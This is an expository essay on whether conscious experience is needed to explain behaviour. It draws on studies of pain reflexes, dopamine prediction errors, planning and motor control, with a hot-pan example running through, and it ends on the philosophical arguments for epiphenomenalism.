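# Is consciousness needed to explain behaviour? What the neuroscience of learning, planning and movement shows

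## The question and the argument behind it

Neuroscientists explain how animals and people learn, plan and move by describing nerve cells, the signals that pass between them and the computations those signals carry out. These explanations leave out what anything feels like. Yet most people assume that their feelings affect what they do, for example that they keep away from hot stoves because burns hurt. Philosophers have debated whether this is true, in roughly the present terms, since the nineteenth century. Experiments on reflexes, decisions and unconscious perception have since become part of the debate.

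A cook grabs a pan handle that is much hotter than it looks. The fingers fly open and the arm jerks back before the cook feels pain. After that, the cook is wary of the handle. The next time the pan comes out of the oven, the cook thinks ahead and fetches a cloth.

The jerk of the arm is a reflex that the spinal cord can produce without the brain. Eckert and Riley (2013), in *The nociceptive withdrawal reflex does not adapt to joint position change*, gave ten volunteers painful shocks to the index finger, which they liken to touching a hot stove. Shoulder and forearm muscles began to respond after about 80 to 90 milliseconds. The onset of pain is harder to time because somebody has to report it. When Thorell, Mahns and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental nerve block study on painful withdrawal reflex responses in humans*, applied shocks to the sole of the foot, the leg muscle responded after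 91 milliseconds on average, while people told to press a button as soon as it hurt took about 259. The second figure includes the time taken to press the button, and the button presses were to a weaker current, so the gap between reflex and pain is smaller than the difference between these times. The reflex also needed a far stronger shock than pain did (a median of 13.5 milliamps against 2.0). These timings make it likely that the cook lets go before the pain starts, but they don't prove it.

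There is better evidence that the reflex can occur without pain. *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness* points out that people with a complete spinal cord injury feel nothing in their legs, yet their legs still pull away from a harmful stimulus. In *Noxious radiant heat evokes bi-component nociceptive withdrawal reflexes*, Franz, Heutehaus and colleagues (2023) applied pulses of laser heat to the legs of fifteen people with spinal injuries. Most of them showed reflexes. The six with complete injuries reported no pain from any pulse, and across the group the frequency of the reflexes did not vary with the pain ratings.

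Deliberate responses differ in that the feeling can come before the movement. In *Temporal relationship between perceptual and physiological events triggered by nociceptive heat stimuli*, Castellote and Valls-Solé (2019) heated volunteers' skin and had them note on a clock when they felt it. The volunteers placed the feeling about 340 milliseconds after the heating began, though the probe took nearly 300 milliseconds to reach full heat. Their fastest voluntary reactions came at about 460 milliseconds, and part of the gap between the two was the time needed to get the hand moving.

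The wariness and the cloth come later still. Ukachoke (2026), in *The causal efficacy of consciousness*, sorts the effects of a similar burn by time. The reflex and the startle come too early for the pain to cause them, but remembering it, reporting it and planning to prevent another come late enough. That timing makes it possible for the pain to be a cause but doesn't show that it is. A falling barometer comes before a storm without causing it, and the brain activity that produces the cook's pain might likewise produce the wariness directly, with the pain as a side effect. Either way, the wariness would not have followed if the cook had not been in pain. Ukachoke argues that the pain does contribute, because later brain circuits need information about what it is like to remember or report it. An opponent can reply that those circuits get the information from the brain activity behind the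 pain, and the timing is consistent with both views.

### Experience and access

In the cook's case, the word "consciousness" covers two things, and the philosopher Ned Block gave them their now-standard names. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to be in a state, such as feeling a burn in the palm. In *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness*, Block (1994) concedes that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to examples, such as seeing, tasting and being in pain. He calls a state access-conscious if its content is available as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. He does not insist on speech, so that chimpanzees can qualify. The cook has access to the fact that the handle is hot, and can therefore warn a colleague or decide to use a cloth.

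Experience and access ordinarily occur together, so it is easy to credit one with the effects of the other. Block's example is blindsight. Patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet some of them can guess the movement or orientation of things there well above chance. They do not use that information spontaneously. In the standard illustration, a thirsty patient does not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. Several writers inferred that the function of consciousness is to make information usable. But the patient lacks access to the glass as well as experience of it, and the lack of access is enough to explain why the patient does not reach for it. The case therefore does not show that experience is needed to use the information. Block allows that the missing experience may be what removes the access, but he objects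 to assuming this without noticing.

The distinction does not prove that the brain contains two separate things. Block (1996), in *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, allows that the two concepts may refer to one thing, as "water" and "H2O" do. Researchers have studied access far more because it is easier to investigate. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, observe that their field has concentrated on what people can do without awareness rather than on what they do because of it.

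### Three senses of "needed"

The claim that experience is needed for behaviour might mean that experience causes behaviour. On this reading, the cook became wary partly because of the felt pain. A cause in this sense does not have to be irreplaceable. Block compares experience to the water in a hydraulic computer, which helps cause the machine's output even if an electrical computer could do the same calculations without water.

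It might instead mean that an explanation of the behaviour has to mention experience. If the cook's pain is a certain pattern of brain activity, a neuroscientist who traces the wariness back to that pattern has cited the pain under another description. Experience would then be a cause of the behaviour, but a complete explanation would not have to call it experience.

Or it might mean that conscious processing, the kind of brain processing that goes with experience and report, has a biological function. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* recalls the philosopher Daniel Dennett's question "then what happens?", meaning what difference it makes to behaviour once something has become conscious. Plaghki, Decruynaere and colleagues (2010) note in *The Fine Tuning of Pain Thresholds* that people born unable to feel pain suffer constant burns, wounds and fractures and, without a protective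 environment, die young. This is strong evidence that the pain system has a function, but much weaker evidence that the feeling of pain has one, because these conditions usually disrupt the nerves' danger signals too, and the loss of those signals might explain the injuries.

In the cook's case, these questions have different answers. Experience does not cause the reflex, and an explanation of the reflex can leave experience out, but the pain system that the reflex belongs to plainly has a function. Someone who thinks that pain is brain activity will say that pain causes the learned wariness and has a function, and that the explanation can still be written in purely neural terms. Someone who thinks that pain is a by-product can agree that the brain processing behind it has a function but deny that the pain causes anything. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* separates the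 claim that most behaviours do not require consciousness from the claim that consciousness has no causal influence. The cook's reflex is some evidence for the first claim but has no bearing on the second.

### The argument in four steps

The case against experience as a cause does not depend on reflexes. It applies equally to fetching the cloth, and it runs as follows.

1. Every movement has a sufficient neural cause.
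2. Experience is not that neural cause.
3. Actions do not regularly have two independent sufficient causes.
4. So experience does not cause movement.

Step 1 applies a more general principle, causal completeness: every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. Muscles contract when nerve impulses reach them, and the impulses come from other neurons or from sense organs. Descartes thought that the soul could move the pineal gland, in the middle of the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) points out that if anything non-physical moved the gland even slightly, the physical account of motion would be false. Step 1 therefore rests on the general success of physics and physiology. Nobody has traced a whole deliberate action, cell by cell, from the sight of the pan to the hand on the cloth.

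Step 1 must also mean that there is a sufficient neural (or at least physical) cause at every link in the causal chain, with no gap for anything else to fill. Otherwise, a brain event could cause pain, and the pain, as something non-physical, could cause the next brain event, which moves the arm. The movement would then have a sufficient neural cause in the first brain event, but the pain would still have contributed to it.

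Most of the disagreement is over step 2. The step is appealing because no description of firing rates and connections, however detailed, seems to explain why the cook's palm feels the way it does, or feels like anything at all. But failing to see why the brain activity and the feeling must go together doesn't prove that they are separate things.

Step 3 allows for coincidences. Several of Caesar's wounds, for example, may each have been enough to kill him. But it rules out that every action has both a neural cause and an experience that are each sufficient on their own. If every action did, the neural cause would have produced the same movement without the experience, so the experience would make no difference, and nobody could ever have evidence that it helped cause the movement. Treating experience as only a partial cause does not solve the problem, since a cause that is already sufficient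 needs no contribution.

With all three premises in place, the conclusion follows. The main positions differ in where they get off:

- Epiphenomenalists, T. H. Huxley among them, accept every step and conclude that brain events cause experiences, which have no physical effects.
- Interactionists reject step 1, because they hold that experience is not physical and does affect the brain.
- Physicalists who identify pain with a brain event reject step 2.
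- Other physicalists hold that mental properties differ from neural ones but depend on them, so the two causes are not independent in the way step 3 requires; Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument is aimed at them.
- Theories that give consciousness a particular job, such as broadcasting information across the brain, mostly treat conscious processing as a kind of neural processing, and so reject step 2 as well.
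- Illusionists think that the brain represents itself as having an ineffable inner experience and that nothing answers to the representation, so for them step 2 concerns something that does not exist, while the representation is neural and does have effects.

### Zombies

Philosophers often test step 2 by imagining a zombie, a physical duplicate of a person that behaves identically but has no experience. The zombie cook has the same burn and the same brain activity, drops the same pan, says "that hurt" and fetches the same cloth, but feels nothing. The claim is that zombies are possible, not that they exist. If they are possible, then all the physical facts together do not determine the facts about experience, and experience is something over and above brain activity.

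The weak point is the step from imagining zombies to concluding that they are possible. People can imagine water that is not H2O, but that doesn't make it possible. Block discusses a less demanding kind of zombie, which processes information as we do but may differ from us physically. An example would be someone in whom a device had replaced the part of the brain responsible for experience and did the same job without producing experience. Block thinks science knows too little about experience to judge whether such a device could exist.

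A zombie would by definition respond exactly as a person does, so no behavioural test could identify one. Experimenters instead study ordinary conscious people who are unaware of one particular stimulus or event.

### How experiments measure awareness

These experiments treat awareness as what a person can report or discriminate, and measure it in two main ways. For a subjective measure, people report what they saw or felt, often on a scale from "nothing" to "clear". An objective measure is usually a forced choice, in which the person must say, for example, whether a shape was a square or a circle, guessing if necessary. They count as unaware only if their answers are no better than chance. Researchers often score the result as *d′*, a measure of how well someone tells two stimuli apart, which is zero at chance.

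Subjective and objective measures of awareness can disagree. People sometimes say that they saw nothing and then guess correctly more often than chance would predict, much as blindsight patients do. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *New methods, old questions*, trace the result back to nineteenth-century volunteers who compared pressures on a finger. The volunteers may have felt a faint difference but been too cautious to report it, in which case subjective measures exaggerate how much people do without awareness. Or they may have felt nothing, and the forced choice picked up unconscious sensitivity, which objective measures would then hide by counting it as awareness.

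Micher, Mazenko and Lamy (2024), in *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception*, tested whether people who classify "unseen" words better than chance do so through conscious glimpses or unconscious processing. Forty students saw an animal's name for 58 milliseconds between two masks, then usually a second, clearly visible name, and judged whether the second animal was larger or smaller than a shoebox. They also rated how well they had seen the hidden word, and on some trials they had to classify it. Clearly seen words affected the speed of the shoebox judgements in both fast and slow trials. Words rated as unseen did so only in the faster half of the trials, though people still classified them better than chance. Micher and colleagues argue that conscious glimpses would have affected the slow trials too, so the classification task was measuring something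 unconscious. Jimenez and colleagues object that the unseen words may just have produced a weaker signal that faded before the slower responses.

Making the forced choice stricter does not solve the problem. Experimenters can degrade a stimulus until guessing falls to chance, but this may also destroy the unconscious processing they are looking for. Micher and colleagues point out that a blindfold would reduce guessing to chance too. The dispute is less stark in practice than in principle, since many studies find that the two measures agree, according to Kiefer and Kammer (2024), in *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness*. Some researchers attribute any above-chance performance to conscious perception by default, and expect those who believe in unconscious perception to prove their case.

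*The perspectival shift* (Stafford, 2014) criticises an even looser standard, which counts an influence as unconscious if people do not mention it when asked what affected them. A cook who avoids the left-hand burner and cannot say why may have clearly felt the original burn. People can be aware of a stimulus without being aware of its influence, so only a test of whether they noticed the stimulus itself can establish that they were unaware of it.

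Both kinds of measure depend on what people can say or do about a stimulus, so they capture something much closer to access than to experience. An experimenter who concludes from a failed forced choice that there was no experience is making an additional assumption.

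## How the brain learns, plans and controls movement

The argument above began from the claim that every movement has a sufficient neural cause. How believable that claim is depends partly on how much ordinary behaviour neuroscientists can already explain. After the reflex, they still have to explain the cook's wariness of the handle, the idea of fetching a cloth, and the steady reach that gets the pan to the table.

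### Learning from the burn

Animals do not learn from every pairing of events. If a light has always come before food, and an experimenter then adds a sound to the light and keeps delivering the food, a rat goes on expecting food after the light but learns nothing about the sound, even though the sound came before food on every one of those trials. Psychologists call this blocking. Pairing alone was not enough for the rat to learn about the sound because the light already predicted the food, so the food was no surprise and the sound added no information.

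Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, connected this idea to cells in the midbrain that release dopamine, a chemical that affects how other neurons fire and how their connections change. They borrowed an algorithm called temporal difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had introduced in the early 1980s. The algorithm gives each situation, or state, a value *V*, meaning the total reward to expect from that point on, with later rewards counting for less. If the values are right, they fit together: the value of one state equals the reward that arrives now plus the discounted value of the next state. If they don't fit, the mismatch is

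δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *V*(*s*) is the value of the state the animal has left, *V*(*s*′) is the value of the state it has entered, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts future rewards. The term δ is the reward prediction error. The learner corrects the old value by some fraction α of the error, so that *V*(*s*) becomes *V*(*s*) + αδ. It uses each moment's estimate to correct the one before, so it can learn without waiting for the final outcome.

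Suppose the cook grabs the same hot handle on three evenings. The two states are "pan out of the oven" and "hand reaching for the handle". The burn counts as a reward of −10, γ is 1, α is 0.5, and both states start with a value of zero.

| Evening | δ on starting to reach | New value of "pan out" | δ at the burn | New value of "reaching" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| 2 | −5 | −2.5 | −5 | −7.5 |
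| 3 | −5 | −5 | −2.5 | −8.75 |

On the first evening, the whole error comes at the burn (−10 + 0 − 0), and half of it is added to the value of reaching. On the second, an error of −5 comes when the hand sets off, before the burn, because the cook has moved from a state worth 0 to one worth −5. The error at the burn is then half as large as it was on the first evening. By the end of the third evening, the pan's coming out of the oven has a negative value too. With enough evenings, both values approach −10 and the burn produces no error. Real cooks need only one burn, which corresponds to a value of α close to 1.

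The equation became famous because it matched recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on to get a reward. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the reward. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer reacted to the reward. If the reward didn't arrive, their firing fell below its resting rate at the moment it was due, more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to mark the time. The equation yields all of these results, which Schultz and colleagues saw in 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons.

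A match like this doesn't show that the neurons cause the learning. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested whether they do in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*. They taught rats that a tone meant sugar water, then added a cue light to the tone. Ordinarily the rats would have learned little about the cue light, an effect called blocking. But in some rats, the researchers made dopamine neurons fire for one second as the sugar water arrived. They did this with optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light from an implanted fibre. When the cue light later came on by itself, these rats looked for sugar more than rats stimulated at other times, and more than rats whose neurons did not respond to the fibre. The difference was clear on the first test trial, though not statistically significant across all three. In a second experiment,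 the researchers replaced the sugar water with plain water. The control rats quickly lost interest, while rats stimulated as the water arrived kept coming back for it.

The cook's case is harder, because a burn is a punishment. Schultz and colleagues found very few dopamine neurons that responded to signals of unpleasant events. There is some evidence that a negative error shows up as a pause in firing. In *Characterization of Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Dynamics during Positive and Negative Operant Reinforcement*, rats' dopamine activity in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main targets of these cells, fell in response to a foot shock and to the signal warning of one. But Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning*, recorded from the midbrain cells and found that shocks raised their activity on average, though less than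 food did. There are probably several populations of dopamine cells, some excited by harm and some inhibited by it.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the inhibition matters. Rats could press two levers for food, but every tenth press on one lever also brought a shock. Ordinary rats soon avoided that lever. Blocking the inhibitory signals to this part of the midbrain during the first two punishment sessions left rats worse at avoiding the lever afterwards. Blocking them in later sessions had no such lasting effect. So some early inhibition seems necessary for normal avoidance, even though a simple minus sign in the equation doesn't describe what the cells do.

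### Where the dopamine theory stands

Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, rank the similarity between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They also expect researchers either to improve the temporal difference theory significantly or to abandon it. Dopamine neurons differ considerably from one another, and the textbook prediction-error pattern is clearest in those that project to the nucleus accumbens. Some dopamine neurons also respond when one reward replaces another of similar value, which should not affect a signal that represents only value.

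Researchers also dispute what the animals learned in the stimulation experiments. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which rats learned which event followed which cue, but stimulating their dopamine neurons did not give the preceding cues any value of their own. On that reading, Steinberg's rats learned that sugar followed the light, rather than that the light itself was good.

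Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, raise a different problem. They trained mice to expect sugar water after a tone, with either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. Mice with the long gap learned in about 9 trials, and mice with the short gap needed about 94. Both groups took about the same total time, so the extra trials didn't make the short-gap mice learn any sooner. Mice that had shocks three times as far apart likewise learned in a third as many trials. The standard theory doesn't predict this, because its α is a free setting that isn't tied to the time between rewards. Burke and colleagues favour a theory in which the brain responds to a reward by searching back for what preceded it.

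The standard theory has gained support as well. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for the wiring that produces δ. They stimulated one type of neuron in the nucleus accumbens of untrained mice with pulses that started suddenly, lasted, ramped up or ramped down. Dopamine rose when the stimulation began, fell when it stopped, and dipped below its resting level while the stimulation held steady, which roughly matched the result of subtracting one moment's value from the next. The steady dip fits the equation with γ below 1, which gives a small negative number there, whereas a pure rate of change would be zero.

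The rival theories disagree about which computation the neurons carry out, and none contains a term for experience. The standard theory leaves it out deliberately. Schultz and colleagues treat "reward" as an operational concept, explained by what it makes an animal do, such as approach, consume and repeat. The cook's burn therefore enters the equation as −10, regardless of how it feels.

### Thinking of the cloth

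A cook who relied only on stored values would avoid the hot handle, and the dinner would burn. To get the pan out of the oven, the cook has to work out a plan that may be new: take the cloth, grip the handle through it and lift. Researchers call these two ways of choosing model-free and model-based control. A model-free controller looks up a value built from past rewards. A model-based controller uses an internal model of what leads to what, and computes an action's value from its likely consequences. Suppose dinner is worth 5, a burn −10 and fetching the cloth −1. Using bare hands is then worth −5, leaving the pan in the oven 0, and using the cloth 4. The model-based cook can choose the cloth without ever having tried it.

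The two kinds of control often look alike from the outside, since either would have a rat press a lever that delivers food. In 1981, Anthony Dickinson and a colleague separated them with what researchers now call a devaluation experiment. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes it. Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then let them eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill, until they ate fewer pellets. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it produced nothing.

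Testing the rats without pellets was essential because it kept them from learning, by pressing the lever, that the result was now unpleasant. The lever's stored value dated from when pellets were good, so a model-free rat should have pressed as before. A rat that combined "pressing brings pellets" with "pellets are now bad" should have pressed less. The rats did press less than others that had received the same pellets and illness at separate times.

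Long practice can change the result. In one comparison, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the food was devalued, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing for food they no longer wanted, much as a person might drive to the old office after changing jobs. Some other experiments with long training have not produced this rigidity. The evidence from the brain for two systems is better. Rats with damage to the outer part of the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex and one of dopamine's main targets, learn normally but keep responding to changes in value however long they train. Rats with damage to its inner part, or to some prefrontal areas, act out of habit even after brief training. In people, the counterpart of the outer part is the back of the putamen. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* reports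 that activity there carries information about stimuli and actions but not about outcomes.

Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed a reason for the brain to have both systems. Looking up a stored value takes little computation but is slow to reflect a change in the world, while working the value out is flexible but takes a lot of computation. In their theory, the two systems compete and the one with the less uncertain estimate controls the action, which would explain why habits take over in familiar settings.

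In earlier experiments by Balleine and colleagues, which used a single bout of illness, rats cut back on lever pressing only if they had tasted the sugar again after being ill. Other laboratories found an effect without the second taste, and in the 2005 experiments the need for it depended on where the action came in a sequence. Rats had to perform one action and then another to get the sugar. Illness alone reduced the second action, but the first fell only in rats that had tasted the sugar again. So some learned actions depend on renewed contact with the outcome. The experiments cannot show whether the rats had to feel the new disgust before it could guide them, because the feeling and the neural response to the taste occur together.

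The link between habits and model-free control is also in question in humans. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that experimenters often fail to devalue the outcome properly, so people who still want it, and sensibly keep working for it, are wrongly classified as acting out of habit. *Maturation of striatal dopamine supports the development of habitual behavior through adolescence* also notes only limited evidence linking habits to model-free control as laboratories usually measure it.

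### Searching the model

The brain also has to use its model to choose what to do. Planning is usually described as a search through a tree, in which each action branches into its consequences and each consequence into further actions. With three options at each of five steps, there are 243 possible plans. da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, studied how people can reduce this search by planning with a simplified representation of the problem. Their volunteers found routes through mazes on a screen and then reported how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were mostly aware of the obstacles that mattered for a good route, but also of irrelevant ones that lay close to relevant ones. A cook heading for the cloth would presumably represent the drawer and the hot pan, perhaps the jug beside the pan, and not the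 calendar on the wall. The reports of awareness serve here as a measure of what the plan contains, and whether a plan has to be conscious is a separate question.

One shortcut between looking up and searching is the successor representation, which *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* describes as a store of long-run predictions. For each state, it records how often every other state is likely to follow, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying these numbers by the reward at each state and adding the results gives the value of the original state. If the cook buys a pan with a cool handle, the reward attached to "hand on handle" changes, and all the values that depend on it change immediately, without a search. But if somebody rearranges the kitchen, the stored predictions become outdated and the cook has to relearn them.

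Activity in the hippocampus is the best candidate for how neurons might run through a path that the body isn't taking. The hippocampus lies deep in the temporal lobe and is essential for memory of places and events. As a rat runs along a track, cells there fire one after another, each mainly on its own stretch of the route. When the rat pauses or sleeps, the same cells can fire again in the same order or in reverse, but much faster, which is called replay. Successive steps are about 20 to 50 milliseconds apart, and a whole sequence takes less than 200 milliseconds, although the run itself may have lasted several seconds. In a related pattern, when a rat is running towards a fork, cells representing the left and right paths can take turns firing on successive cycles of a rhythm of about 8 hertz, so each path is represented for roughly an eighth of a second at a time.

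Replay would be useful to the cook even without a choice to make. After one burn with α set to 1, reaching for the handle is worth −10, but the sight of the pan is still worth 0 because it came before the error. Without replay, the algorithm lowers the pan's value only when the cook reaches for the handle again, whether or not the cook is burned. Replaying the sequence from pan to reach would produce the error of −10 internally and update the pan's value that same evening.

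Neuroscientists are more certain that replay happens than that animals use it to make choices. Some replayed sequences run ahead of the animal towards a goal, but others retrace past routes or follow paths it doesn't take, and the same mechanism may serve mainly to store memories. Replay also occurs outside the hippocampus. Wittkuhn, Krippner and colleagues (2025), in *Replay in the human visual cortex during brief task pauses*, scanned people as they viewed sequences of images and found replay in the visual cortex during pauses of only ten seconds. This replay was related to how well people had learned to predict the next image, but not to whether they could describe the sequence.

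*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* proposes that the striatum handles quick responses in stable settings, the hippocampus handles places where the layout is fixed but rewards change, and the prefrontal cortex handles familiar kinds of problem that keep changing, while slow step-by-step search is used for new kinds of problem. The proposal comes from comparing computational models on different tasks, and the paper acknowledges that animals may solve many laboratory tasks by simpler means. Researchers have made some progress in linking such models to cells. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, an artificial network learned to plan routes much as people do, and on a simpler choice task it represented the value of two options in a format also found in recordings from macaques.

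### Moving the hand

The cook now has a plan and has to get the cloth round the handle. Information from the eyes and the hand takes roughly a tenth of a second to affect a movement already under way, and a hand moving at 50 centimetres a second travels 5 centimetres in that time. A cook who relied only on this delayed information would always be correcting an error that had already changed, and the hand would swing back and forth around the handle.

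The accepted solution is a forward model, a neural prediction of what a movement will do. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to circuits that predict where the hand will be and what it will feel, before any feedback arrives. Because feedback describes the recent past, the brain has to compare it with what it predicted for that earlier moment, then use the difference to correct its current prediction.

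How much to correct depends on how reliable each source is. Suppose the forward model puts the hand 10 centimetres from the handle, give or take 1, while the eyes, looking through steam, put it at 13, give or take 2. The best estimate weights each source by one over the square of its uncertainty. The prediction gets a weight of 1 and the eyes ¼, or 0.8 and 0.2 of the total, so the estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 13 = 10.6 centimetres. Its uncertainty is about 0.9, smaller than that of either source alone. If the steam thickens and the eyes' uncertainty rises to 3 centimetres, their share drops to 0.1 and the estimate to 10.3. If instead an unfamiliar heavy glove raises the prediction's uncertainty to 3 centimetres while the eyes' stays at 2, the eyes get most of the weight and the estimate rises to about 12.1. People reaching for targets in the laboratory adjust their reliance on vision in much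 this way.

The first of those estimates also equals the prediction plus a fifth of the error (10 + 0.2 × 3), the same form as the update for the burn. But this error is about where the hand is rather than how good things are. The brain uses it both to correct the movement in progress and to improve the forward model for next time.

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, seems to do much of that second job. People with cerebellar damage can still move, but their reaches overshoot and waver, as expected if they are relying on late feedback. They are also slow to adapt when prism glasses shift the apparent position of things, whereas most people learn to correct for the shift within a few dozen reaches. The basal ganglia, which include the striatum, have more to do with which movement to make and how vigorously. In Parkinson's disease, dopamine cells that supply the basal ganglia die, and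 people find it hard to start moving and then move slowly. The motor cortex sends commands to the spinal cord, and in humans it is especially important for skilled use of the fingers.

Rats need the motor cortex to learn a precisely timed skill but not to perform it afterwards, according to work by Bence Ölveczky's group at Harvard that Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* reports. The group had expected learned skills to reside in the motor cortex. They rewarded a dozen rats for pressing a lever and pressing it again 700 milliseconds later. After 10,000 to 15,000 tries, each rat had settled on its own way of filling the gap, such as scratching the wall, and repeated it almost exactly. The researchers then destroyed the motor cortex, and the rats performed the same routines with the same timing as before. Rats that lost the motor cortex before training never mastered the task, even after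 months. Some structure below the motor cortex could therefore carry out the skill alone once the rats had learned it.

It is doubtful how far this applies to the cook. Ölveczky distinguishes learned sequences from dexterity, which does need the motor cortex, and folding a cloth round a handle takes dexterity. The experiment does show that the brain region an animal needs in order to learn a behaviour may not be the region that later produces it, so a neural explanation of an action has to specify how practised the action is.

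### How complete the neural account is

Neuroscience now has some explanation for each part of the cook's evening, and experiments that intervene directly in the brain support some of these explanations. Stimulating dopamine neurons makes rats learn what they would otherwise ignore, and lesions to the striatum make their behaviour more or less habitual, depending on which part is damaged. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between brain activity and behaviour.

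Still, no one has traced a whole deliberate human action through the brain, partly because the most detailed recordings come from animals doing simple tasks. In people, brain scans average over huge numbers of neurons, and electrodes, which surgeons usually implant for medical reasons, record only a tiny sample. Researchers know less about how the parts of the process connect than about the parts themselves. For example, nobody can yet say which cells turn the thought of a cloth into the command to open the drawer.

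The accounts of the individual parts are also incomplete. Campbell and colleagues demonstrated a circuit that could compute δ 28 years after the monkey recordings, but they did so in mice, using artificial stimulation. When they used this stimulation in place of a natural reward, the dopamine response to the cue was only about 5 per cent as large as the response to unexpected water. Schultz and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that almost nothing was known about how the brain keeps track of a signal over time, though their equation depends on its doing so. Burke and colleagues' results suggest that the equation may also treat time incorrectly.

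So the claim that neurons alone are enough to make the cook fetch the cloth is partly an extrapolation, from simple actions to complex ones and from the links researchers have examined to those they haven't. Scientists often extrapolate like this. Meteorologists haven't tracked every droplet in a storm, but nobody doubts that it is made of air and water. The gaps in the account exist because researchers don't know which neurons do what, not because they have looked closely and found neurons firing without a physical cause. However, their measurements are too coarse to rule out a very small influence of some other kind.

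## Views on which experience is something more than brain activity

Brain measurements cannot yet rule out a small non-physical influence on the brain, but few neuroscientists think there is one. The question matters most to people who believe that the cook's pain is something more than brain activity. If the physical world is causally complete, a pain of that kind seems to have no effect on the cook's behaviour.

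### Why many accept causal completeness

One reason is the conservation of energy. Contracting a muscle takes energy, and so does opening a channel in the wall of a nerve cell. If a non-physical pain supplied that energy, the body would gain energy from no physical source. Around 1900, the American chemist Wilbur Atwater and his colleagues kept volunteers in a sealed chamber for days at a time and compared the energy in their food with the heat and work they gave off. After the researchers allowed for changes in the energy stored in the body, the totals agreed to well within one per cent.

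This is good evidence against a soul that powers the body, but it doesn't rule out a subtler influence. A resting adult gives off roughly 100 joules of energy a second, so measurements that were off by 0.2% would miss 0.2 joules a second. Opening one ion channel takes about 10⁻²⁰ joules, so a non-physical cause could open more than 10¹⁹ channels a second without being detected. Conservation of energy also doesn't determine which of two outcomes occurs when both take the same energy. And an interactionist can point out that energy stays constant only in a system that nothing acts on from outside, so using the law to rule out an outside influence assumes that there is none.

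The record of physiology is better evidence. In the early nineteenth century, many biologists believed that living things depended on a vital force that chemistry could not explain. Physiologists kept finding ordinary chemistry and electricity instead. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the nerve impulse as a flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell's membrane. Their equations predicted a speed of about 19 metres a second for an impulse in a squid's giant nerve fibre, and they measured about 21. Human neurons use the same kinds of channel, so an extra influence would have to act in some waking brains but not in the squid's nerve. Nobody has looked for one with similar precision in the human cortex during a deliberate choice, though no neuron has yet been found whose behaviour seemed to require it.

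Chance complicates the claim because, on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, some events have only a probability and no sufficient cause of any kind. Defenders of completeness then have to say that earlier physical events fix the probability of each later one, and that nothing non-physical changes it. Some interactionists have concentrated on this probabilistic version of the claim because it is much harder to check.

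### Huxley's automata

In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), the biologist T. H. Huxley argued for epiphenomenalism partly from cases in which complicated behaviour seems to go on without consciousness. Frogs that had lost parts of their brains still swam perfectly well when thrown into water. He also described a soldier, Sergeant F., who had suffered a skull fracture from a bullet. For about a day once or twice a month, F. did not respond to pins, electric shocks, sounds, smells or most of what was in front of his eyes, yet he could roll a cigarette or write a letter.

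Once, F. was writing on a stack of ten sheets when somebody pulled away the top one. He looked slightly surprised and carried on at the same point on the next sheet. After this happened several more times, he signed a sheet that was otherwise blank. Then he went back to the top, moved his lips as if reading, and wrote corrections on the empty paper exactly where the faulty words would have been.

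Huxley admitted that nobody could prove that F. was unconscious, but he saw no evidence, in animals or in people, that consciousness changes anything in the body. He compared it to a locomotive's steam whistle, which accompanies the engine's work without influencing the machinery. In his view, the feeling of deciding to move is only a sign of the brain state that causes the movement. He called people "conscious automata", though he thought they could still be free in the ordinary sense, as a greyhound is when nothing stops it from chasing the hare it wants to catch.

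The cases are weaker evidence than Huxley suggested. Even if the frogs and the sergeant felt nothing, the cases would show only that some complicated behaviour, like the cook's reflex, can occur without consciousness. F. was also less capable than usual. He took no notice of a lighted match in front of his eyes, although he could use the one in his hand, and he made corrections on blank paper. Perhaps he needed consciousness to do better, or perhaps his injury had disrupted the brain processes that normally go with it. Huxley's conclusion therefore depends more on his assumption that the body is a machine than on these examples.

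Huxley called his view "automatism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the term "epiphenomenalism" came from medicine, where an epiphenomenon is a symptom that accompanies a disease without affecting its course.

### One cause with two effects

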